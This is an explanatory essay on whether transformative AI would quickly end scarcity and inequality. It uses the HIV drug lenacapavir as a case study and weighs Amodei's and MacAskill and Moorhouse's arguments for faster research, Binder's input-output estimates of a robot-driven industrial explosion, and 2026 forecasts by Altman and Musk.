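# Would transformative AI end scarcity and inequality quickly, or would physical production hold the benefits back?

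## What is claimed and what the terms mean

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence able to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, usually by doing most human cognitive work. Some people expect it to bring cures, cheap energy and greater equality within about a decade of its arrival. Others answer that ideas are only one input, and that somebody still has to test, manufacture, install and pay for the things they describe. The argument mixes three questions that have different answers: how fast knowledge grows, how fast people can make and deliver goods, and who receives them.

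### One medicine, five steps

Lenacapavir is an injection that protects against HIV for six months at a time. Its history has five steps: discovery, testing, manufacture, delivery and access.

Discovery took about ten years. In 2006 a group at the American drug company Gilead Sciences began looking for a drug that would attack the capsid, the protein shell around the virus's genes, which most scientists thought was too hard a target. By Gilead's account, the group screened hundreds of thousands of compounds, found only weak ones, and had nearly reached a dead end by 2009. In January 2010 the group got a new direction from a conference poster. The chemists then spent six more years making and testing over 4,000 molecules before they had the drug.

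Trials of the drug for treatment and prevention then lasted more than five years, according to the Fogarty International Center's *To reach its full potential, lenacapavir requires additional global health research* (2026). The two main prevention trials enrolled nearly 10,000 people, and in one of them no girl or young woman on the injections caught HIV. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug for prevention in June 2025, roughly nine years after the chemists found it.

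Manufacture of lenacapavir overlapped with testing because Gilead paid for it early. According to Gilead's *Accelerating Global Access to Lenacapavir*, the company began investing in production in 2024, before it knew whether regulators would approve the drug. In October of that year it gave six generic drug makers royalty-free licences to supply 120 poorer countries. A cheap copy still took two more years. In November 2026 ABC News reported, in *Approval of cheap version of HIV-prevention shot raises hopes*, that the FDA had approved the first one, from Dr. Reddy's Laboratories in India.

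Gilead's own doses of lenacapavir reached sub-Saharan Africa in November 2025, five months after the American approval, which was very quick by past standards. The first generic doses arrived in Zambia a year later, with Uganda and Zimbabwe next in line, according to The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). But the doses protect people only once they are injected, and clinics must test each person for HIV before every injection, because resistant virus has turned up in people who took the drug without knowing they were already infected.

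Access depends on law and money. The generic will cost about $40 a year. Gilead's version has an American list price of $28,218, about 700 times as much, and Gilead's patent keeps the generic out of the United States. The $40 price applies only in licensed countries. Make Medicines Affordable's *Activists Demand $40-a-year Generic Price for Breakthrough HIV Prevention Drug* objects to this limit. Even in the licensed countries, someone has to pay the $40. Carolyn Amole of the Clinton Health Access Initiative told ABC News that 20 million people worldwide need preventive HIV medicine. At $40 each, the drug would cost $800 million a year, not including nurses and clinics.

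Funding was already short in April 2026. AVAC (2026), an advocacy group for HIV prevention, put Gilead's initial capacity at 7.5 million person-years of protection over three years, while donors had committed to fund about 2 million. The November news report describes demand exceeding supply in poorer countries. The two accounts can both be true if people wanted more doses than arrived but no one had agreed to pay for the extra doses Gilead could have made.

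### What a faster first step is worth

AI could speed up each of these steps, but probably by very different factors. The review *From Lab to Clinic* reports that developing a drug, from discovery to approval, usually takes 10 to 15 years. If the process took 15 years and discovery accounted for 5 of them, AI that made discovery instant would cut the total to 10 years, making the whole process only 1.5 times as fast.

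For steps that follow one another, the general rule is

T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ

where t is the time a step takes today, s is the factor by which AI speeds it up, and T is the new total. Raising s₁ without limit removes t₁ and does nothing to the rest. In the example, doubling the speed of everything after discovery would save five years too, exactly as much as abolishing discovery.

Estimates differ on how much of drug development time goes to discovery. Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, a study for the US government, estimated that, on average across many kinds of drug, laboratory and animal work takes 31.2 months, the three phases of human trials take 27.8, 34.0 and 38.0 months, and the FDA's review takes 16.2 months. Companies often start one phase before the previous one has finished, and adjusting for that overlap with the study's own ratios gives a total of about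 9.8 years. The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process* gives a much longer time for discovery, about 6 years, followed by 2 to 3 years of preclinical work, 4 to 7 years of trials and 6 to 12 months of review.

| Case | Years to approval | Years that become instant | Years left | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 15 | 5 (discovery) | 10 | 1.5 times |
| Averages from Sertkaya and Berger | 9.8 | 2.6 (laboratory and animal work) | 7.2 | 1.4 times |
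| Ranges from The Scientist | 12.5 to 17 | 6 (discovery) | 6.5 to 11 | 1.5 to 1.9 times |
| Lenacapavir, 2006 to 2025 | 19 | 10 (discovery) | 9 | 2.1 times |

Lenacapavir gains the most because it was unusually hard to discover, but even its wait only halves. The second row overstates the time AI would save, because its 2.6 years include animal studies, which take time however well they are designed.

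The sum gives the wait for one drug that succeeds, but most candidates fail. Sertkaya and Berger calculate that only 8.5% get from the laboratory to the market. Better candidates would mean fewer wasted trials. Faster discovery could also send many more candidates into trials at once. With enough patients and money to test them all, ten drugs could arrive after the same ten-year wait instead of one.

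Early results suggest that AI's help is uneven here too. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that close to 90% of AI-discovered molecules got through phase 1 trials, which mainly check safety, against 40 to 65% historically. In phase 2, where researchers look for signs that a drug works, the rate was about 40%, the same as before. The sample is small, and critics point out that many of these projects chose well-understood biology, where safety problems are rarer. If the phase 1 gain is real, replacing the 60.2% that Sertkaya and Berger use for that phase with 90% would raise the overall success rate from 8.5% to about 12.7%, a worthwhile improvement but far less than a tenfold gain.

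### Scarcity, bottlenecks and diffusion

Scarcity is a condition in which people want more of a good than is available at no cost. By this definition, lenacapavir at $40 is still scarce, though far less so than at $28,218. "Ending scarcity" can mean making certain goods so cheap that hardly anyone goes without them, which has happened before, or it can mean ending scarcity in general. Positional goods are an obstacle to the second. A positional good is one whose value depends on others not having it, such as a house in the best location. Robots could build a million copies of the house, but they couldn't put them all in that location.

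*The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) separates inputs that an economy can reproduce, such as computers and robots, from those it cannot, most clearly land but also raw materials and perhaps energy. The relative prices of computers, robots and human labour may fall, while those of energy, food and housing rise.

A bottleneck is the input or step that limits total output, so that adding more of anything else helps little. In Korinek's account, land was the bottleneck before the Industrial Revolution. Labour then became the bottleneck, and its scarcity raised wages so much that living standards in advanced economies are now about twenty times what they were before. AI that could replace workers would remove that bottleneck, and another would take its place. The HIV drug lenacapavir faced a similar series of bottlenecks on a smaller scale. Chemistry held it up until about 2016,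 then trials did, and by 2026 the bottleneck was largely money.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much faster or better a task gets done when more intelligence goes into it and all else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. In 2009, when Gilead's chemists were almost stuck, the returns to a cleverer idea were very high. They look much lower for the donors' budget in 2026, though perhaps not zero, since a cleverer manufacturing process might lower the price further.

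Diffusion is the spread of a working technology to the people and firms that could use it. It can be slow even when the product is good and cheap. Daily pills that prevent HIV cost $40 a year, yet AVAC puts their current market at only 3 million people. AVAC's scenario for lenacapavir reaches 3.4 million users in 2028, about a sixth of the 20 million in need. One reason is that people do not always start taking an available medicine or stay on it. The field of implementation science, as the Fogarty International Center describes it, studies how to get proven treatments into ordinary use.

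### Kinds of inequality

"Inequality" can mean at least three things. Income inequality is about differences in what people receive over a year in wages, profits, rent and benefits. Wealth inequality is about differences in what they own, less what they owe. Inequality of access is about whether they can get a particular good at all, such as a medicine or reliable electricity.

These need not move together. A $40 injection narrows the gap in access between a woman in Lusaka and a woman in Chicago without changing either woman's income. Workers' incomes can also fall while national income rises. The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers, and the rest goes to the owners of capital and land. In an economy that produces 100, a labour share of 60% gives workers 60. If output rises tenfold to 1,000 and the labour share drops to 5%, workers receive 50, so they are poorer unless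 they also own shares or receive benefits. These numbers are invented, but Korinek reports simulations with a similar pattern, in which output grows more than tenfold over 20 years while wages collapse.

Each kind of inequality also exists both within countries and between them. Gilead's licence, for example, treats countries differently, while distance from a clinic affects people within the same country. A poor country might catch up with rich ones while the gap between its own citizens widens, and a single worldwide measure would combine the two changes. The remedies also differ, because a government can tax the winners at home and compensate the losers, but Korinek sees no effective mechanism for doing so across borders.

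### Where AI stands, and the four positions

By late 2026 AI systems had proved major open problems in mathematics and were writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Amodei lists both achievements in his definition of "powerful AI", which would outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Both are cognitive work, and they suit AI because a computer can check a proof or run a program without a patient, a factory or a building permit. Amodei's powerful AI would have no body of its own, although it could direct robots, laboratory equipment and people.

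What would follow from such a system? Four positions recur.

- Rapid abundance: very capable AI would speed up the whole research process so much that, in Amodei's forecast for biology, 50 to 100 years of progress would fit into 5 to 10.
- Robots remove the manufacturing limit: Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that once robot factories can build more robot factories, physical output would compound too, starting later than the growth in machine intelligence and at first more slowly.
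- Tasks left to humans hold growth back: the economist Charles Jones argues that a chain of tasks moves at the pace of its "weak links", so that the large gains wait until machines can do nearly all of them (Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, sets out the case).
- Adoption and institutions set the pace: regulators, managers and customers change their ways slowly, a limit that Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, trace through several studies by other economists.

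The camps disagree less than their labels suggest. Amodei accepts that experiments on cells and animals run at a fixed speed and that laws and habits slow progress. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note. Much of the disagreement is about how much the later steps would speed up, and how soon intelligence would overcome whatever limits that speed-up.

All four positions leave open whether people will share the gains. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* lists economic growth and income distribution as separate research challenges. Someone can expect robot factories to double their output every year and also expect a handful of firms to own them. Expecting slow growth is likewise compatible with thinking that a modest gain, such as a $40 injection, will go mostly to people who have very little.

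## The case for rapid abundance

The most detailed case for rapid abundance is Amodei's, from October 2024. He asked what millions of fast, expert AI systems, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", could achieve in the five to ten years after they arrive, which he thought might be as early as 2026. He thought they would not remake the world in days, because someone would still have to build hardware and run experiments. He found it equally implausible that they would add very little, since he could think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster.

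### Why biology might move ten times faster

Amodei bases his forecast for biology on an estimate that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in the field. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often, and he gives several reasons. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used for gene editing in general. Successful projects have often been small and short of money. Most of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue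 many at once.

The AI in this argument analyses data, plans experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new ways of measuring. At ten times the current rate of discovery, 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years. Amodei is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because each round of experiments takes time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

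The reasons are suggestive, but each has a weakness. A scientist with one great success gets better students and equipment for the next, so repeated success doesn't show that skill alone was responsible. CRISPR also looks easier in hindsight than it was, because nobody knew at the time which of many bacterial oddities was worth the effort.

The overall speedup also depends on how the fast and slow parts of biology combine. Suppose half of all progress speeds up tenfold and the other half stays as it is. If the two halves add together, biology moves 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast, which still gives 55 years of progress in a decade. If they must happen in sequence, as in drug development, it moves 1 ÷ (0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8, times as fast. Amodei is more hopeful than either calculation, because he believes the rest of biology mostly follows from the big discoveries.

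The results he considers likely include cures for most mental illness, a human lifespan of 150 years, and a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths. He points out that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in fifty years and 87% in a hundred, and a 95% cut would take about 148 years. His cancer forecast therefore requires the trend itself to improve, in addition to fitting a century of progress into a decade.

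### Five limits, and ways round them

More intelligence adds little wherever something else is in short supply. Amodei lists five things that can run short or get in the way.

| Limit | Amodei's example | A possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments must wait for the result of the last | Learning from cells in a dish what now takes live animals |
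| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | Building a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies pulling on one another by gravity soon become unpredictable | Precise tools, such as gene editing, that work without a full prediction |
| Constraints from humans | Regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts | Better-run clinical trials, or new places with less bureaucracy |
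| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

In complex systems, even enormous improvements can have little effect. In a chaotic system, for example, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends useful prediction by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

Amodei's central claim is that most of these limits are strict at first but loosen over time, as intelligence makes it possible to get around them. He seems right about the direction, but getting around one limit often means running into another. A bigger accelerator needs land, steel, permits and years of construction, and researchers would have to check any substitute for animal tests against real animals or people before relying on it. Amodei calls the speed and order of these changes the key question, and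 his answers to it are informed guesses.

Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he seems to assume, without arguing for it, that AI will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years. Amodei says in a footnote that AI will probably build better AI, but he expects this to matter less than people imagine because the other limits would remain.

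Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, expects large gains from AI even if people are already near the point where more intelligence would add little. He observed in 2026 that AI had solved famous mathematical problems while daily life remained much the same. One explanation he considers is that intelligence has diminishing returns, because anyone can learn only so much from limited data about a chaotic world. But he thinks AI could bring abundance without superhuman genius. Companies can increase the total amount of thinking by building data centres to run more AI workers, whereas nobody knows how to raise the human birth rate much. Each system can also handle large amounts of data, so AI may master patterns too complex for one person to grasp or explain, as it did with language.

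### What Amodei expects for poor countries

Amodei is less confident that AI will reduce poverty than that it will advance science. He argues that invention depends very directly on intelligence, while corruption, weak institutions and distrust of treatments that work also hold back economic development.

He is most hopeful about health, where he guesses that perhaps half of AI's benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Public campaigns wiped out smallpox in the 1970s, and some future treatments would be easier to deliver than today's, such as a malaria vaccine that needs only one dose. As a rough comparison, AVAC's scenario has lenacapavir reaching about a sixth of the people who need it by 2028, some three years after approval. Delivering half of the benefits within ten years is therefore plausible, provided donors pay.

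For incomes he describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year. Half of the growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of new technology. There is a precedent for 10%, which several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century, but he offers none for 20%. The sum is

income after n years = income today × 1.2ⁿ

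which gives 2.5 times today's income after 5 years and 6.2 times after 10. Amodei puts output per person in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000, so it would reach about $5,000 and then $12,400. He says this would match China's current level in five to ten years. China's figure was about $13,000 when he wrote, so the claim roughly holds at ten years and fails at five. It also needs 20% growth per person. If the economy grew by 20% and the population by 2.5%, income per person would rise only 4.8 times, to about $9,700.

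He also hopes that much of the rest of the developing world would pass the current American level of $75,000 per person, but this does not follow from the same growth rate. A country would have to start above $12,000 to reach that level in ten years. India, which starts at about $2,700, would reach about $17,000.

Whether AI reduces inequality between countries depends on how fast the rich ones grow. Americans produce about 37 times as much per person as people in sub-Saharan Africa. With African growth at 20% and American growth at 2%, the ratio would fall to about 7 in a decade. If AI raised American growth to 20% as well, the ratio would not change. Amodei himself says that those who are behind won't fully catch up, at least in the first few years.

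### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) extends the argument from biology to technology as a whole.

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort, which they measure by how many human researchers could do the same work, grows at least 25-fold. Each year companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running AI, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work.
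2. AI effort will probably match human effort within two decades. From then on, total effort grows at nearly the pace of AI.
3. Even if that pace slows to fivefold a year, ten years of it multiply research effort by about ten million.
4. A century of progress in a decade needs an increase of only about 600 times.
5. Slow experiments and scarce equipment raise the requirement, perhaps to 10,000 times. Ten million is still a thousand times more than enough.

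The figure of 600 comes from a standard economic model of research:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, allows for duplicated work, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. The exponent β, set at 2.4, makes new ideas harder to find as technology advances. For technology to start advancing ten times as fast, research effort must immediately multiply by 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep up that speed as ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. By the end of the decade, effort must therefore be about 620 times its starting level.

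The weakest point is λ. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss an alternative they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, in which researchers first do the work they can divide up, until almost all that remains is experiments that must run one after another. The speed of progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times the effort makes progress about 13 times as fast, even before ideas get harder to find. With λ at 0.75, the same increase would make it about 178,000 times as fast at first. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under Trammell's version "the case no longer seems clear". The margin in the fifth step therefore depends on research staying easy to divide among millions of AI workers, and nobody has tried research on that scale.

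They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, to speed up least. They argue that because overall progress is an average across fields, a century's worth could arrive in a decade even with no progress in medicine. They add that AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on choosing the best experiments.

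That reply works for the average but does little for a patient who needs a drug, because advances in mathematics are no substitute for it. The average can also shift towards the slow fields, because people may spend a smaller share of their money on whatever becomes cheap, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note in another footnote. The two optimistic arguments also differ on medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse put drug development near the bottom of their list, while Amodei is most confident about medicine, partly because he expects very effective drugs to pass through trials quickly.

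In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, technology now improves by 1.25% a year, which multiplies its level by about 3.5 over a century. They expect this to more than double average incomes. That would be extraordinary in a single decade, but people with two or three times today's income would still have to choose what to buy. For anything closer to the end of scarcity, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on robots that build more robots and factories.

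### What company leaders said in 2026

In 2026, Amodei turned to the risks of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* and repeated his earlier definition of powerful AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, made the bolder public promises that year.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman named intelligence and energy as the fundamental limits on human progress and predicted that both would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He wrote that people could then have anything else, but only in theory and on the large condition that they also have good governance.

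Altman sounded less patient by December 2026. In a podcast translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), he said the world was on the eve of the singularity, the point at which AI makes change too fast to foresee. He expected the next models to invent things nobody could have invented before, and mentioned new chips and perhaps space elevators. Yet in August, according to the headline of 新浪网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of another interview, he had admitted several misjudgements and said that AI was not changing the world so fast.

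Tribuna's *Sam Altman asegura que la IA abaratará los costos* (2026) reports Sam Altman's view that AI will lower prices and make society richer even if GDP falls. This is possible. If a family pays $100 a month for tutoring and AI provides equally good lessons for $1, the family is $99 a month better off, while recorded spending falls until they spend the money on something else. But the tutor loses $100 a month, and the example applies only to things AI can supply cheaply.

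Musk's promises were larger. *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in December he forecast a "universal epic income" within five to ten years, enough for anyone to visit the Moon or Mars. In July he had said that money won't matter in 2036. According to *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026), he told a White House audience in September that AI and robots would most likely bring an age of abundance, with better healthcare for everyone.

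Musk expects robots to produce the abundance. Tesla began early production of its humanoid robot Optimus in October 2026 and aims to make about 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, or roughly a million a year. Building a billion robots would take about 960 years at that rate, or ten years if output doubled every year from there. Musk expects billions of robots within 10 to 15 years, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克提出“全民史诗级收入”* (2026). That is later than his date for the incomes the robots are supposed to produce. He also conceded that the physical world changes more slowly than the digital one, because someone must build the robots and solve tens of thousands of supply problems.

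Musk is vaguer about how robots would turn into income. He told his interviewer that a driver could run 20 self-driving cars and earn 20 times as much. One driver might, but if every driver did it, 20 times as many cars would compete for passengers and fares would fall. Passengers would benefit, but drivers would not earn 20 times as much. When the interviewer asked where ordinary people would get their buying power, Musk answered that they could rent the robots. He had earlier proposed government payments, and argued that these would not cause inflation because output would grow faster than the supply of money. That is sound for average prices if output does grow that fast, but the argument is no evidence that it will, and the payments could still push up the price of land.

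The claims therefore deserve different weight. Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse give mechanisms, numbers and reasons they might be wrong, so readers can see which step they disagree with. Altman's argument about prices is narrower. Musk mostly asserts his dates, and he has been revising his forecast since 2016, when he thought a universal basic income was fairly likely.

Gioino recalls two older forecasts of the same kind. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, suggested that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week within a century. Incomes in rich countries grew about as much as Keynes expected, but people used most of the gain to buy more things rather than to work less.

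### Which goods are expensive for lack of knowledge?

All these forecasts assume that faster discovery makes goods less scarce. One way to test this for a particular good is to imagine that someone published complete, working instructions for making it. If the price would then collapse, a lack of knowledge was keeping it expensive.

Some goods are unavailable because nobody knows how to make them. For example, nobody can buy a drug that reliably prevents Alzheimer's disease, at any price. Discovering one would not be enough to get it to patients, but it is the necessary first step.

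Other goods depend on knowledge that nobody can write down. Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion describes the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chip-making machines, which are so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. The skill of making them consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees, and no single person knows them all. Refining rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate from one another, is similar, and Chinese refiners have had four decades to learn how to do it cheaply. Smith thinks that AI could watch such work through cameras and sensors, suggest small improvements and test them quickly. If so, AI would lower manufacturing costs as well as produce inventions, which is a stronger case for abundance than new science alone. The idea is plausible, but nobody has yet demonstrated it at that scale.

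Lenacapavir fails the test in the United States, where Gilead's patent keeps the price high although manufacturers already know how to make the drug cheaply. The usual defence of drug patents is that companies must recover the cost of discovery and trials. If AI greatly reduced those costs, governments would have less reason to allow such prices, though they would still have to change the law.

The case for rapid abundance also fails for housing in the best locations, because land there is scarce. Energy is a mixed case because better designs would help, but most of the world already knows how to build power stations and solar panels and still has to buy and install the equipment.

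## The case that robots would remove the manufacturing limit

A factory owner who buys a second set of machines needs a second set of workers to run them, and nobody can manufacture workers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that the supply of workers has always been the main limit on physical production. Binder uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. If such AI could also operate robots, companies could produce workers much as they produce trucks. An "industrial explosion" would follow, in which robots build factories, the factories build more robots, and output compounds.

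Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces worn-out equipment. In Binder's view, they have little reason to build many more factories because nobody would be free to work in them, and robot workers would remove that obstacle. The argument requires no new science beyond the AI itself, so it does not depend on how much AI would speed up research.

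### Three stages

In May 2025, Davidson and Hadshar set out three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR describes how people might wear head cameras and earpieces and do unskilled physical jobs while AI supplied the expertise. Lee thinks an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, but he doubts that people would put up with it.

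In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the system of robots and factories could at first copy itself about once a year. They assume that AI does all the thinking while physical technology stays as it is today.

The third and most speculative stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things at the scale of molecules and might copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and Will MacAskill call it "atomically precise manufacturing" in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, where they also discuss weekly doubling. The evidence comes partly from biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if useful robots could replicate as fast as fruit flies, industry might expand at a similar pace. Flies show that fast copying is physically possible, but they grow from food that other organisms have already made, and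 they don't have to produce steel or microchips.

Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to lag behind software. An AI company can quickly copy a better program onto all its chips, but a better robot has to be built before it can be used. The world also starts with very few capable robots. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* draws the same contrast. AI that improves its own software can use existing computers, but AI that expands the supply of chips needs robots to mine and transport raw materials, build chip factories and run them.

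Another way to estimate the speed is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse take a $100,000 robot that replaces a worker on $50,000 a year and assume it earns its owner five times that salary, so it would pay for itself in less than six months. Binder considers a $30,000 robot that does the work of someone paid $30 an hour but runs day and night. It would earn about $263,000 a year and cover its price in six weeks.

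However, a short payback time doesn't mean that the number of robots could grow just as fast. Even if a robot earned back its price in six weeks, it might not be possible to double the number of robots in that time, because that would take more metal, electricity and factory space. Each robot's earnings would also shrink as robots became common and stopped competing with workers paid $30 an hour. An estimate of how fast the whole system could grow has to include everything the system uses.

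### The arithmetic of machines that make machines

Economists do this counting with an input-output table. Each column lists one sector's purchases over a year, and each row lists one sector's sales, as the International Input-Output Association explains. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the maximum growth rate of an economy described this way.

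Take an economy that makes only machines and materials. The inputs it needs, for each unit produced in a year, are:

| | To make one unit of machines | To make one unit of materials |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used up | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Materials used up | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Machines that must be in place | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Suppose it produces 300 units of machines and 100 of materials a year. Production uses up 30 + 20 = 50 machines and 90 + 10 = 100 materials. No materials are left over, but 250 machines are. The producers need 0.9 × 300 + 1.0 × 100 = 370 machines in place. If they add all 250 new machines to those 370, and each starts work as soon as it is finished, the economy grows at

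g = 250 ÷ 370 ≈ 0.68 a year

The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by g, which gives 1.03 years. The economy grows fastest with three machines per unit of materials, because any other ratio would leave it with too little or too much of one good.

If people take half of the 250 machines for their own use, perhaps as cars or washing machines, only 125 add to capacity. Growth halves to 0.34 a year, and doubling takes 2.05 years. Wear also slows growth. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, 37 of the 250 would be replacements, and doubling would take 1.20 years even if people took none for their own use.

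If each new machine starts work half a year after completion, the growth rate must satisfy g × e^(0.5g) = 0.676, which gives 0.52 and a doubling time of 1.33 years. Delays hold back a fast-growing economy more than a slow-growing one, because the idle machines could have produced more machines in the meantime.

In real factories with human workers, the 250 new machines would be of little use without enough extra workers to run them. All the growth in the example depends on leaving workers out.

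### Binder's estimate for the United States

Binder applied the same method to the US government's tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. The full calculation is in his technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses 398 of them. The general equation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x is the output of every industry, A is what production uses up, D is what replaces worn-out equipment, B is the equipment and buildings that must be in place, and g is the growth rate. The example above is the same equation with two industries and no D.

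The example gives an answer similar to Binder's but doesn't support it, because its numbers are invented to give a doubling time of about a year. Binder's numbers come from surveys of real businesses. He also counts buildings, roads and power lines, and adds two industries that barely exist in the 2017 tables, one making robots and one supplying the computing to control them. He then subtracts from the growth rate step by step.

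| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with equipment used as much as today | Doubling time with factories staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output consumed | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

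Each row includes the deductions from the rows above it. The claim that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays, therefore assumes that people consume almost none of the growth. Binder says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That is about twice the second row's figure for factories staffed day and night, so it seems to leave out the delays and the costlier fuel. A little over two years is a better estimate.

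The price of robots has little effect on growth. In the fastest-growing economy, robot-making would be only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, while construction and machinery together would be more than a third. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, doubling would still take between 1.5 and 2.1 years before the later deductions. The computing cost is less certain than the robot cost because Binder relies on an estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of ten thousand. In a reply to readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he accepts that computing a thousand times more expensive could be a strong drag on growth, though he expects costs to keep falling.

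### A slow start and higher prices

These rates apply to an economy that already makes goods in the right proportions, and the American economy does not. Machinery would have to rise from about 1% of output to 17%, and metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%. The country would first need to use its few machine-tool makers and steelworks to build many more.

Binder models that change in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses electricity as a measure of the whole economy because everything needs it and power stations are slow and expensive to build. In his model, electricity output would double in about four years and double again in another two. In a version where equipment runs as many hours as today and construction has no delays, reaching eight times the current output takes 7.7 years. People's consumption does not rise in that version. Binder calculates that even if people consumed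 80% of output, electricity would double in under six years with factories staffed day and night and no construction delays. If they consumed 70% and construction added a one-year delay, it would take just under seven years.

Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise before they fall, because investors in the early years of an industrial explosion would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Houses and refrigerators, for example, could at first become more expensive. More people might also work in factories for a while, which fits Davidson and Hadshar's first stage.

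A few doublings of physical output would not satisfy everyone either. Binder estimates that giving the whole world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, which he thinks would be possible within a decade or so of full automation. That is a reasonable inference from his growth rates, but the goods would reach people only if the owners of the machines stopped using most of the output to build more machines.

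### Materials, methods and permits

Binder argues that even if raw materials grew scarce and ore became much more expensive, growth would slow very little, because mining is only about 1% of output. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed twenty times as much equipment per tonne, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.75 a year.

An economy ten times today's size, with ten times as much wiring and machinery, would need more than 5 billion tonnes of copper. Geologists estimate that the world has 5 to 6 billion tonnes, including undiscovered deposits. Makers of cables and motors would have to switch to aluminium, which is very common and works well, although the motors would be about 1.3 times as large. Oil is a tighter limit, because building an economy four times today's size would use up most of what is left. Binder calculates that with solar panels and batteries instead, growth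 would drop to 0.45 a year, even before accounting for construction delays. A reader objected that the four hours of battery storage he assumes are too few for reliable power, and Binder agreed.

Binder argues that holding production methods fixed at those of 2017 makes the calculation too cautious. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* he drops that assumption and gets a doubling time of four to eight months. Robots don't need offices, canteens or vehicles with a driver's cab. Cheap robot labour would also make some older methods worth using again, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which employed many more people than a modern one but needed far less equipment per tonne.

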